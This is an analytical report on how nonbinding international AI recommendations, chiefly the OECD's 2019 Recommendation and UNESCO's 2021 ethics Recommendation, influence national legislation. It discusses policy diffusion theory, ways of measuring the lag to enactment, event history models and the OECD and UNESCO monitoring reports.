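# How Quickly Nonbinding International AI Recommendations Reach National Law

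## Nonbinding AI recommendations and what counts as reaching law

Since 2019, governments have agreed on several international texts about artificial intelligence (AI) that create no legal obligations, which lawyers call soft law. Two have especially wide backing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019. The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Both combine general principles, such as transparency and accountability, with policies for governments to pursue. The European Union and a number of countries have since passed AI laws, parts of which resemble the recommendations. How much the recommendations influenced those laws, and how long that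 took, depends partly on what one counts as reaching law.

### Recommendations, treaties and statutes

Here, a recommendation is a formal text without legal force that an international organisation adopts for governments to follow. In notes attached to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD sorts its instruments by legal effect. Its Decisions bind every member that did not abstain when they were adopted, and its international agreements bind the parties. Its Recommendations are not legally binding, but they "represent a political commitment", and the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry them out. An adherent is a state that has formally accepted a Recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. A government that adheres and then does nothing has broken a political promise, which may embarrass it, but no court will hear a case against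 it.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that none of the signatories had ratified it by March 2026. At that point the treaty had little more legal force than a recommendation.

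Statutes are passed by a national legislature and apply to companies, public agencies and individuals within the country, usually with a regulator or a court to enforce them. The EU's AI Act can be treated as a statute for most purposes, although a supranational body made it. As Golpayegani and colleagues explain, it is an EU regulation, so it takes effect without further national legislation, binds private companies directly, and can be relied on in the ordinary courts of the member states. The OECD and UNESCO texts have none of these effects unless a national or EU legislature writes their content into law.

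### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD wrote its text quickly. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group. The group, more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers meeting as the OECD Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries, the 36 members at the time and six others, signed up at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

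Government experts sat in the drafting group, so the text included some national thinking from the start. AIhub also notes that the European Commission, which backed the OECD principles, had its own expert group, which had just produced ethics guidelines for AI. Both facts complicate any later claim that the text influenced national policy. Where national policy shaped the international text first (reverse influence), later agreement between the two is not evidence that the text had an effect.

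The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active role in the life of an AI system, including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate it. The second contains five recommendations to governments. In the current version they have these names, except that the full title of the second principle also mentions fairness and privacy:

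| Principles for AI actors | Recommendations to governments |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Investing in AI research and development |
| Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem |
| Transparency and explainability | Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI |
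| Robustness, security and safety | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation |
| Accountability | International co-operation for trustworthy AI |

Some recommendations are much closer to law than others. Under the transparency principle, AI actors should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and should give anyone harmed by its output enough information to challenge that output. A legislator could easily turn either provision into a legal duty, but a court would probably struggle to apply a phrase like "inclusive growth".

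The half of the Recommendation for governments contains little about legislation. The third recommendation comes closest, under which governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks". The other four concern research money, data and computing infrastructure, skills, help for displaced workers, and cooperation abroad. A government could carry out the entire Recommendation through grants, training schemes and voluntary guidance, without introducing a bill. The lack of an AI statute therefore does not by itself show that an adherent has ignored the text.

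At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the OECD Recommendation. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023. The G20 principles create no legal obligation either, but through them a country can have endorsed the substance of the OECD principles without appearing on the OECD's list of adherents.

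The OECD Council has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an "AI system", in part to make clear that the text covers generative AI. On 3 May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and said that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. It also moved risk management and the tracing of data and decisions into the accountability principle, stressed that countries should make their rules work together, and renamed the second principle, which in 2019 was "Human-centred values and fairness". These changes help in tracing borrowed language, because a phrase that first appeared in 2024 cannot have reached a national law from the 2019 text.

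In its report to ministers on how countries had carried out the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) listed 46 adherents as of December 2023: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When it announced the May 2024 revision, the OECD (2024) gave the number as 47, now including the European Union. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, which makes 48, although the OECD's overview page still gave 47 in 2026. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) placed the country among ten adherents from outside the OECD, which fits a total of 48 if the EU is one of the ten.

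### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's text is broader, and more direct about legislation. The organisation's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, asked for it in November 2019 and adopted it on 23 November 2021, near the end of a session that ran from 9 to 24 November. (Some accounts give a date two days later, when UNESCO presented the text to the public.)

The adopted text of UNESCO (2021) recommends that member states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis" by taking appropriate steps, "including whatever legislative or other measures may be required". One of its stated objectives is to guide states in writing legislation. It is addressed to governments, both as users and developers of AI and as the authorities responsible for legal frameworks, and also gives ethical guidance to companies and other private actors. It covers AI systems from research and design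 to dismantling, with special attention to UNESCO's own fields of education, science, culture and communication. A summary in a policy database, the OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists eleven areas of policy action, including data, labour markets, health and the environment.

UNESCO offered no single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. A statute needs a definition to fix what it covers, and a drafter looking for one would find a compact paragraph in the OECD recommendation and a long description in UNESCO's. Even if the two recommendations were equally influential, the OECD's influence would therefore be easier to see in the text of statutes.

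All 193 of UNESCO's member states at the time adopted the Recommendation, according to UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the General Conference can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority vote, while a convention needs two thirds. No state has to sign a recommendation or take any separate step at home. Golpayegani and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the text as one that 193 countries signed, or as a consensus among all the recognised countries of the world. A non-member's adherence to an OECD recommendation is a stronger signal, because its government has to seek it out.

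The United States, the world's leading AI power, was also missing. It had announced its withdrawal from UNESCO in 2017, and under the constitution a notice takes effect on 31 December of the following year, so it was outside the organisation from the end of 2018 and had no vote in 2021. It had also left in 1984 and stayed away for two decades, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). President Biden's administration brought the country back in 2023, but President Trump's gave notice again on 22 July 2025. The United States remains a full member until that withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Rejoining in 2023 did not amount to endorsing the AI recommendation, because a returning state only deposits a new acceptance of UNESCO's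 constitution, and that step does not concern recommendations adopted in its absence. The United States has adhered to the OECD Recommendation throughout.

### Duties that come with a nonbinding text

UNESCO's member states don't have to adopt the measures in its recommendations, but they do have to submit the texts to their national authorities. UNESCO's constitution is a treaty, and under Article IV each member state "shall submit recommendations or conventions to its competent authorities" within one year of the close of the session that adopted them. The session that adopted the AI Recommendation closed on 24 November 2021, so the deadline was 24 November 2022. The authorities that receive the text are not required to act on it.

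The constitution does not define "competent authorities". Where a recommendation calls for legislation, the term most naturally means the legislature, but a government could plausibly send the document to a ministry and consider its duty met. If governments did submit the recommendation to their parliaments, there should be records from 2022, such as a tabled document or perhaps a ministerial statement. The United States was not a member at any point in that year, so the duty never applied to it.

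UNESCO's members must also report on what they have done about recommendations, at times the General Conference sets. The Conference then considers the reports or summaries of them.

The OECD asks less of governments. Its Council only invites adherents to spread the text. The OECD's own digital policy committee is formally responsible for reporting on how countries have carried out the Recommendation. It had five years from adoption to do so and delivered its report in April 2024. The revised text requires another report within five years of the revision, by May 2029, and at least one every ten years after that. The committee relies heavily on information from national officials, whom the OECD invites twice a year to enter their countries' AI policies in a database. Governments that want to look diligent have an incentive to enter many policies.

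### From endorsement to a law in force

Several stages separate an international text from a binding national law, and studies of influence differ in which stage they treat as the endpoint.

1. Endorsement. A government votes for the text or adheres to it. This is usually the work of a ministry and diplomats, and parliament may hear of it late or never.
2. Strategy. The government publishes a national AI strategy, a plan for AI covering the whole country. The OECD counted 41 adherents with one in January 2024. A strategy can promise a law, but it is not one.
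3. Parliamentary mention. A minister, a member or a committee cites the recommendation in a debate, a written question or a report.
4. Bill. Someone formally proposes a law. Many bills die in committee or when an election intervenes.
5. Enactment. The legislature passes the bill and it receives whatever signature the constitution demands.
6. Entry into force. The law starts to have legal effect. Legislatures often postpone this, and may set later dates again for particular duties or for penalties.

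The gaps between stages can be long even when nothing goes wrong. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024.

Countries do not take these steps in order. A few had national AI strategies in 2017, two years before there was an OECD Recommendation to endorse. A member of parliament can introduce a private bill that quotes the OECD at length while the government's own strategy does not mention it. And a country may enact a law for reasons unrelated to any recommendation, such as a domestic scandal or a wish to trade with the EU on easy terms.

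### Three forms of uptake

Uptake is the appearance of a recommendation in national law-making. It can be a mention, copied wording or an enforceable duty, and only a duty changes what companies have to do. For example, the OECD recommends that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. A legislature could mention the OECD Recommendation by stating in the preamble to an act that it has had regard to it. It could copy the OECD's sentence on awareness into a list of aims, with or without credit. Or it could create an enforceable duty by requiring every company that runs a chatbot to tell customers they are interacting with an AI system, and empowering a regulator to fine companies that do not.

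The three rank differently by legal weight than by value as evidence. A mention in a preamble may oblige nobody to do anything, but it is almost proof that the drafters had the text in front of them. A duty to disclose chatbots has legal force but is weak evidence of where it came from, since consumer law, earlier ethics guidelines and common sense all support the same duty. Copied wording falls between these two as evidence. If a long and slightly odd phrase appears in two documents, someone probably borrowed it, and the dates will often show who. The legal weight of copied wording varies a lot, since a borrowed list of aims may have little effect, while a borrowed definition determines which systems every other clause in the act applies to. The OECD reports that the EU's AI Act adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, which makes the definition one of the more consequential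 pieces of copying in this field, even though a definition by itself imposes no duty.

The OECD's own examples show why the distinctions matter. Its 2024 report lists many governments that refer to or draw on its principles: Israel and the United Kingdom in cross-sectoral principles, Japan in government initiatives, and Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye in national strategies and governance frameworks. These examples are fairly convincing evidence that officials read and used the Recommendation, but they hardly count as evidence of uptake in statutes, because strategies and guidelines are not statutes.

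### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time from the adoption of an international text to a stated national event, normally the enactment of a law. The figure depends so heavily on the choice of dates that two careful people can calculate lags that differ by years for the same statute.

In an invented example, the government of Varenia published a national AI strategy in November 2020 and adhered to the OECD Recommendation in May 2021. A member of parliament first cited the Recommendation in May 2022, and the government introduced an AI bill in May 2023. A committee then amended the bill to include the OECD's revised definition of an AI system, and parliament enacted the bill in November 2024. The act entered into force in May 2025, and its penalties began to apply in May 2026. The table gives the number of months from four possible starting events to each of these steps. Strictly, only the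 first and third columns measure a lag from the adoption of a recommendation.

| Finishing event in Varenia | From OECD adoption (May 2019) | From Varenia's adherence (May 2021) | From UNESCO adoption (Nov 2021) | From the OECD's revised definition (Nov 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy (Nov 2020) | 18 | −6 | −12 | −36 |
| First mention in parliament (May 2022) | 36 | 12 | 6 | −18 |
| Bill (May 2023) | 48 | 24 | 18 | −6 |
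| Enactment (Nov 2024) | 66 | 42 | 36 | 12 |
| Entry into force (May 2025) | 72 | 48 | 42 | 18 |
| Penalties apply (May 2026) | 84 | 60 | 54 | 30 |

Varenia wrote an OECD text into statute within a year, but seven years passed before anyone there risked a fine, so soft law can look fast or slow depending on which event is counted. The strategy has a negative number because it came out before Varenia adhered. Adherence therefore cannot have caused it, but the Recommendation itself, then 18 months old, might have.

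The twelve-month figure is accurate for the act's definition but misleading for the rest of the act. Parliament was already working on the bill when the OECD revised its wording, and replacing one definition with another in committee is quick. Deciding whether to legislate, and on what, took far longer. A single statute can therefore have several lags, and a short lag for a copied phrase is weak evidence of how quickly a new duty could move from a recommendation into law.

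The most workable convention for comparing countries is to count from the adoption of the international text to the enactment of the national law. Both dates are public, and the starting date is the same for every country. However, this lengthens the lag for countries that adhere late. Saudi Arabia adhered 73 months after the OECD adopted its text, and the lag for any Saudi statute would include those months. The convention also gives no exact lag for countries that have not legislated. For an original OECD adherent without an AI law in early December 2026, the lag is at least 90 months, or at least 60 if counted from the UNESCO text. An average over only the countries that have passed laws excludes these countries, so it makes the passage from recommendation to statute look faster than it is.

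## Why a text without legal force might change national law

If nonbinding texts change national statutes, they do so by changing what governments believe about a policy or expect from each other. Political scientists study such effects as policy diffusion, in which one government's or organisation's choice changes the chance that another government makes the same choice. In *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) take independent decisions as their null hypothesis, which means assuming that each government acted for its own domestic reasons until the evidence shows otherwise.

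Simmons and her co-authors asked why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy spread so widely in the 1980s and 1990s, and sorted the possible answers into learning, competition, coercion and emulation. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) then tested versions of all four on the smoking restrictions that the 675 largest US cities adopted between 1975 and 2000. Cities are an imperfect guide to countries, but there were enough of them to separate the mechanisms statistically, which would be very hard with the AI statutes passed so far.

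### Learning, competition, coercion and emulation

Governments learn when evidence from elsewhere changes their beliefs about what a policy does. Simmons and colleagues describe one version, Bayesian updating, in which a government starts with an estimate of how well a policy works and revises it with each new result from abroad. Governments can learn the wrong lesson, partly because they pay most attention to famous successes and to countries they already talk to. If learning drives AI legislation, we should expect laws to come late, after the first ones have produced results, and mostly in countries that resemble the pioneers. We should also expect drafters to keep the clauses that worked and rewrite the rest. Learning can therefore explain little about the earliest AI laws, since the EU's AI Act entered into force only in August 2024. A recommendation has no results of its own to learn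 from, although it can pass on expert opinion about which risks warrant a law.

When a policy gives one country an edge in attracting investment or selling exports, its rivals come under pressure to follow. In the research that Simmons and colleagues introduce, developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors for trade and capital had signed. Competition can also discourage governments from regulating. Shipan and Volden found that cities hesitated to restrict smoking while nearby cities had no such rule, as one would expect if they feared losing customers. A country that hopes to attract AI companies may likewise wait for its rivals to regulate first. Among countries that court the same firms, competition should therefore produce a long wait and then several laws in quick succession. Those laws should share definitions, because a company selling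 in five countries prefers to classify its products once. A recommendation could shorten the wait by giving rivals a common text to follow at the same time.

Coercion covers pressure from powerful states or from bodies they influence, such as the conditions that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches to loans. In softer forms, a large economy changes its own rules and smaller ones have little choice but to follow. To show coercion, a researcher must name the powerful actor, show that it wanted the policy, and identify how it applied pressure. If coercion is at work, the countries most dependent on that actor should legislate first, soon after its demand and in words close to it. The OECD lends no money, but it decides who may join, and some of the non-members that adhered to its AI Recommendation, such as Brazil and Peru, have sought membership. The EU can apply stronger pressure,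 since foreign companies must comply with the AI Act to sell AI systems in its market. Neither kind of pressure clearly forces a country to pass its own AI statute. Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, compared the topics of national AI policies and found patterns that cast doubt on accounts in which great powers simply set the terms.

A higher level of government can also keep lower ones from passing laws. In Shipan and Volden's data, a state law that barred cities from making their own rules cut the odds of a new city restriction by 94%. The AI Act may have a similar but milder effect on EU members, which have less reason to write national AI statutes when an EU law already covers many of the same issues.

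Emulation means adopting a policy because respected peers have it, or because it has come to seem like something a modern state does. The adoption is often symbolic. Simmons and colleagues cite research by David Strang and Patricia Chang, who found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights but that spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. If governments emulate each other's AI laws, followers should act soon after a prestigious country or organisation does, even if they have no AI industry to regulate. Their laws should also stay close to the wording of the law or text they copy, and contain many principles but little enforcement. Of the four mechanisms, emulation probably suits a recommendation best, because an OECD or UNESCO text gives governments prestige and ready-made wording for free.

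Shipan and Volden call emulation "imitation" and distinguish it from learning, in which a government studies the policy itself instead of copying another government. They measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city already had the restriction. When imitation was the only mechanism in the model, this roughly tripled the chance of adoption. When they added the other mechanisms, the odds were only about 58% higher, since much of what had looked like imitation was learning. Imitation also faded quickly. When they used the policies of two years earlier, the imitation estimate fell by nearly half, while the estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. If countries behave like these cities, a government that has not copied a recommendation within a few years is unlikely to do so through imitation, although it may still legislate for other reasons.

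### Norms and tipping points

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) covers timing in more detail. It defines a norm as a shared standard of how states ought to behave. Campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, first use an organisation as a platform to persuade some governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments agree, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads in a cascade, as others follow to gain legitimacy or to fit in. Eventually people take it for granted and stop arguing about it. Many norms never reach the tipping point.

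A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it, according to Finnemore and Sikkink. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. The campaign against landmines was far quicker. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had signed the treaty by the end of the year. Which states join also matters. Britain and France produced landmines, so their support in mid-1997 carried more weight than support from a country that had none to give up. The norm spread even though the United States did not join.

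Whether AI has reached the threshold depends on what counts as adopting the norm. If a vote for UNESCO's text is enough, all 193 members adopted it at once in November 2021. If adoption requires a statute, about 64 countries would have to legislate before this theory gives reason to expect rapid spread. Women's suffrage is the closer parallel, because states adopted it by changing domestic law, whereas the landmine figures count support for a treaty. The critical states for advanced AI would have to include the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and neither has endorsed both recommendations.

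Finnemore and Sikkink argue that before the tipping point, domestic movements drive most of the change, and people with a minority position at home cite international norms to strengthen it. If that is right, the first AI laws should come from countries where people were already pressing for one. Those people would cite the recommendation, and it might help them win, but they would not have got the idea from it.

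### Why governments choose soft law

Governments often prefer a nonbinding text even when they could negotiate a treaty. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, gives the classic explanation. Their term "soft law" also covers binding agreements with vague duties or no court to interpret them. A hard agreement takes a long time to negotiate, because each side guards against promises it may regret, and it requires governments to give up some control over their own affairs. A softer one is quicker to reach, leaves room to adjust, and allows states with different aims to agree. The OECD had its Recommendation within a year, whereas the Council of Europe's AI treaty still had no ratifications 18 months after it opened for signature.

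*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives further reasons why states choose soft law. Sometimes states only need to coordinate, and a legal obligation would add little because no state gains by departing from the shared rule once everyone knows it. States may also want to limit the damage from violations. When one state punishes another for breaking a treaty, both usually lose, so a softer promise can be better for everyone if breaches are likely. States also choose soft law when they expect the rules to need changing and are content to let some group of states lead the revision. The OECD revised its AI Recommendation twice within five years, which fits this last reason well.

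These reasons suggest that governments will write a recommendation's definitions into law fairly easily and its expensive duties slowly, if at all. Defining an AI system is close to a pure coordination problem, since most governments gain from using the same definition and few care strongly which one. A duty to test systems before sale, or to compensate people the systems harm, imposes costs that governments and companies will fight over.

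### Stepping stone or substitute

Scholars disagree about whether soft law leads to binding law or takes its place. Part of the disagreement comes from treating treaties and national statutes as the same kind of binding law. A state that stays out of a treaty because it is reluctant to give up sovereignty has no such reason to avoid a statute, since its legislature can repeal the statute whenever it likes. A recommendation could therefore replace a treaty and still lead to dozens of national laws.

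The strongest argument that a nonbinding text leads to national law is that it makes the law easier to write. Ministries have already argued over the vocabulary, and some of their officials helped write the text. Drafters can reuse definitions that other governments accept. Campaigners can also put ministers in an awkward position by asking why the government will not enact what it has endorsed abroad. Finnemore and Sikkink add that writing a norm into an international organisation's rules makes it clearer what would violate the norm, and a legislature needs that clarity before it can attach penalties.

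However, governments can also point to a recommendation instead of passing a law. A minister who faces demands for regulation can answer that the country follows the OECD principles, publish a strategy, and set up an advisory council. All of that counts as carrying out the Recommendation. Companies that prefer voluntary rules can publicly make the same argument. The demand for legislation may then weaken before anyone drafts a bill. Many governments similarly ratified the welfare treaties without spending more on welfare.

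A recommendation's effect depends on how much pressure for a law would have existed without it and how it changed that pressure. Adherents should legislate sooner than similar countries that did not adhere if the text mainly helped people who wanted a law, and later if it mainly gave reluctant governments an excuse to wait. Both effects could occur in the same country. A government might use the principles for several years to put off a bill, then copy them into the bill once it can no longer delay. The bill's wording would then be strong evidence of the recommendation's influence, even though the recommendation had delayed the law. The argument that recommendations are a stepping stone to law seems more convincing for definitions and simple disclosure duties, while the argument that they substitute for law seems more convincing for obligations that cost companies a lot of money.

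### Other explanations for similar laws

Similar national laws are weak evidence that a nonbinding text influenced them, because several other processes could also make laws alike. Gilardi (2016) points out that convergence, the growing similarity of policies in different places, is an outcome, while diffusion researchers study the process.

Governments may have reacted to the same event rather than to a recommendation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators in many countries became interested in AI at about that time. ChatGPT's release cannot explain laws that were already proposed, such as the European Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021, although it could still have changed their final versions. The OECD's new definition of November 2023 was partly a response to generative AI, so when a law from 2024 resembles it, both may be responses to ChatGPT.

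A shared problem can have the same effect without any single event. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared public lists of the AI systems that governments use. The lists shared a core of descriptive fields but showed no significant tendency to converge over time or by region. Das and Guha note that these similarities could come from common administrative problems or from the limited vocabulary for describing AI. They argue that identifying a mechanism requires evidence of a link between adopters, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance. The same caution applies to words like "transparency" in statutes, because engineers, researchers and companies had published AI principles with similar contents before the OECD adopted its own. A drafter could have found the word in many places.

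A government may also have copied a law from another jurisdiction. A parliament outside Europe that adopts the OECD's definition may have taken it from the EU's AI Act, perhaps without its members ever reading the OECD text. The recommendation would then have had some influence, but only through the EU. Features that the recommendation lacks can help identify the source. The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavy duties on the high-risk ones. The OECD Recommendation has no such tiers, so a foreign law that contains them probably draws more on the AI Act.

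Influence may also run from national policy to the international text. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that many international norms, including women's suffrage, began as domestic ones. A country's later statute may match a passage in the OECD Recommendation because the country's own officials supplied that passage. Researchers can check for this in national drafts and strategies written before the Recommendation was adopted in May 2019.

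Selection is probably the hardest of these problems, because governments tend to commit to what they already intend to do. Simmons and colleagues mention an argument that governments often take IMF loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions. They also note that Latin American leaders may have sent economics students to Chicago because they already favoured free markets. Similarly, a government that plans an AI law may adhere to the OECD Recommendation as a first step. Adherence would then accurately predict legislation without causing it. The problem is serious for non-members, which have to seek adherence out. It matters less for countries that were already OECD members in 2019, because they all signed up at the start. All of UNESCO's members adopted its text together, so selection hardly arises there, but there are also almost no other countries to compare them with.

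### Event history analysis

Researchers can include several of these explanations in one model by using event history analysis, a set of methods for studying whether and when something happens. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) applied it to the spread of lotteries among US states from 1964 to 1986. Earlier studies had usually tested domestic causes and neighbours' influence separately, so they could mistake two similar states acting alike for one state copying the other.

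For AI laws, the data would have one row for each country in each year. A country stays in the risk set until it passes its first AI law. The hazard is the chance that a country still in the risk set legislates in a given year. Analysts cannot observe this chance directly, so they code each row 1 if the country passed a law that year and 0 if it did not, then estimate how the hazard varies with the country's circumstances. In Berry and Berry's data, New Hampshire, the first state with a lottery, contributes a single 1, in 1964, while a state that still had no lottery in 1986 contributes only zeros.

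Those zeros account for countries that have not yet passed a law. Their final lag is unknown, but each year without a law is evidence that the hazard, the chance of passing one in a given year, is low.

A simple model for AI laws could take the logit form, which keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 1:

log[h / (1 − h)] = a + b × Adherent + c × Neighbours + d(year)

Here h is the hazard for one country in one year, and h / (1 − h) is the odds of legislating. "Adherent" is 1 if the country had adhered to the recommendation by the end of the previous year, and 0 otherwise. "Neighbours" is the number of neighbouring countries that already had a law by then. The constant a sets the starting level, and d(year) takes a separate value for each year, which accounts for anything that affected all countries equally, such as the release of ChatGPT. The coefficient of interest is b. If b is 0.69,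 adherence doubles the odds of legislating that year, because e to the power 0.69 is about 2.

Berry and Berry used a probit model, which is similar to a logit. Caudill, Ford and Mixon (1995), in *A Discrete Time Hazard Model of Lottery Adoption*, used a logit and also found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if a bordering state had one. In Berry and Berry's model, a state with average finances had a 1.3% chance of adopting a lottery in an election year if no neighbour had one, and a 23.4% chance if six did. In the year after an election, the same change raised the chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%. Berry and Berry concluded that outside influence matters most when politicians already have a motive to act. This would be important if it also held for recommendations. But their equation has no term for this interaction, so the pattern comes from the shape of the probit curve. A study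 of AI laws should test the interaction directly, with a term that multiplies adherence by some measure of domestic demand.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of countries pass an AI law within five years, and that the hazard h, the chance that a country without a law passes one in a given year, stays constant. Then 90% still have no law after five years, so (1 − h)⁵ = 0.9, and h is about 0.021, or 2.1% a year. Half of the countries will have passed a law after about 33 years, when (1 − h)ᵗ = 0.5. The right-hand column of the table gives the result if a recommendation doubled the odds for every country.

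| Years since the start | Share with a law, hazard 2.1% | Share with a law, odds doubled (hazard 4.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 19% | 34% |
| 20 | 34% | 57% |
| 33 | 50% | 75% |

If the starting hazard was this low, it would take about 17 years for half of the countries to have a law, even with a strong effect that doubled the odds.

The assumption of a constant hazard is doubtful. Simmons and colleagues found that liberal policies spread along an S-shaped curve, with slow early adoption, then a rapid phase, then a levelling off. If AI laws follow that curve and the rapid phase is still to come, 33 years is too long. But the hazard can also fall because the keenest governments legislate first, leaving the reluctant ones, in which case 33 years is too short. *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors*, a reanalysis of the lottery data, criticizes diffusion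 research for largely ignoring such changes in the hazard.

Another problem is the small number of laws. In the invented case, 193 countries would produce about 19 laws in some 925 country-years. Berry and Berry got clear results from similarly sparse data, with 27 lottery adoptions in only 3% of state-years. But the states they studied shared a constitution, a language and a definition of a lottery. Countries differ far more, so an estimate of b from 19 laws would have a wide margin of error.

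### Isolating the effect of a recommendation

The coefficient b measures the effect of adherence only if adherents and non-adherents would otherwise have had the same hazard, after accounting for the differences included in the model. The OECD's first 42 adherents and the rest of the world are far from meeting that condition. Most of the 42 were rich countries with capable ministries and some AI industry, and many would have considered AI laws anyway.

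Late adherents offer a better comparison. An analyst could test whether the hazard rose after adherence in a country such as Saudi Arabia, which adhered in June 2025, relative to countries of similar income and region that had not adhered. The countries should also match on whether they had a national AI strategy or a pending bill before adherence, since a pending bill already shows an intention to legislate. The comparison would be most convincing if something unrelated to AI determined the date of adherence. An application for OECD membership might do so, although applicants often reform many laws at once.

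The content of laws provides another test, which does not depend on why a country adhered. Many proposals for AI principles were in circulation before May 2019, and the OECD adopted only some of them. If its text had an effect, the proposals it adopted should have become more common in later laws than equally popular ones it left out, and the gap should be wider among adherents. The revised definition of November 2023 allows a sharper version of this test, because some legislatures were already considering AI bills with their own definitions. If a bill switched to the new wording within months, in a country with no other reason to change it, that would be good evidence that the drafters followed the OECD on the definition.

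## Monitoring reports and comparisons across countries

The OECD and UNESCO check how governments carry out their recommendations, mainly by asking officials what they have done. Neither organisation tries to estimate what those governments would have done without the recommendations. Academic researchers have compared the resulting documents, and other groups count the strategies and laws that governments produce. These sources show fairly well how far AI policies have spread since 2019, but they reveal much less about why.

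### The OECD's five-year review

The OECD has surveyed national AI policies since 2020, and its 2024 report to ministers draws mainly on the results. National contact points fill in a structured form for every policy, including its budget, target groups and type of policy instrument. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and the OECD attributes 850 of them to the 46 adherents and the European Union. If every adherent reported, that is an average of about 18 initiatives each, compared with about 7 for the other 23 jurisdictions. However, most adherents are rich countries, which run more government programmes of every kind, so the gap is weak evidence that adherence made a difference.

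Almost any government activity can count as an initiative. Under the recommendation on skills and the labour market, the OECD lists Australian doctoral scholarships, British master's courses for people from outside science and engineering, and Korean school textbooks on AI ethics. It also lists the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy's programme to attract researchers. Canada launched that strategy in 2017, before the OECD adopted the Recommendation.

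By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. The OECD compared the strategies with its principles and found that most cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, research funding and skills. Almost any AI strategy would cover most of these topics.

The better evidence comes from governments that say they used the text. Besides the national strategies in Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye, the OECD names public-sector guidelines in Denmark and Ireland, Mexican recommendations on personal data in AI, and draft Japanese guidelines for business. The US standards agency NIST used the OECD's method of classifying AI systems in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Nearly all of these documents are guidance. The only statute in the report's summary of texts that refer to or draw on the OECD's work is the EU's AI Act, which adopted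 the OECD's definition of an AI system.

In December 2023 the OECD also sent a questionnaire to the national delegates in its AI working group. Most respondents reported that adhering to the principles had helped them, and a few were neutral. The respondents' main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money, and several thought the principles would not control AI's risks without regulation. These complaints deserve more weight than the praise, because officials had little reason to invent them.

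The OECD gives the number of respondents for only two questions. Seventeen answered the question about generative AI's greatest opportunities, and seven answered the one about its greatest risks. Even if all of them were adherents, that is 37% and 15% of the 46 adherents. The OECD nevertheless wrote that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, although a majority of seven could be as few as four governments.

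### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO works more closely with individual governments. Its main tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which assesses whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to govern AI in line with the Recommendation. UNESCO launched it in December 2022 at the request of member states. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains that staff turned the Recommendation's themes into numerical and qualitative indicators in five groups: legal, social, economic, scientific and technological. Each assessment also includes a national consultation and ends with advice to the government.

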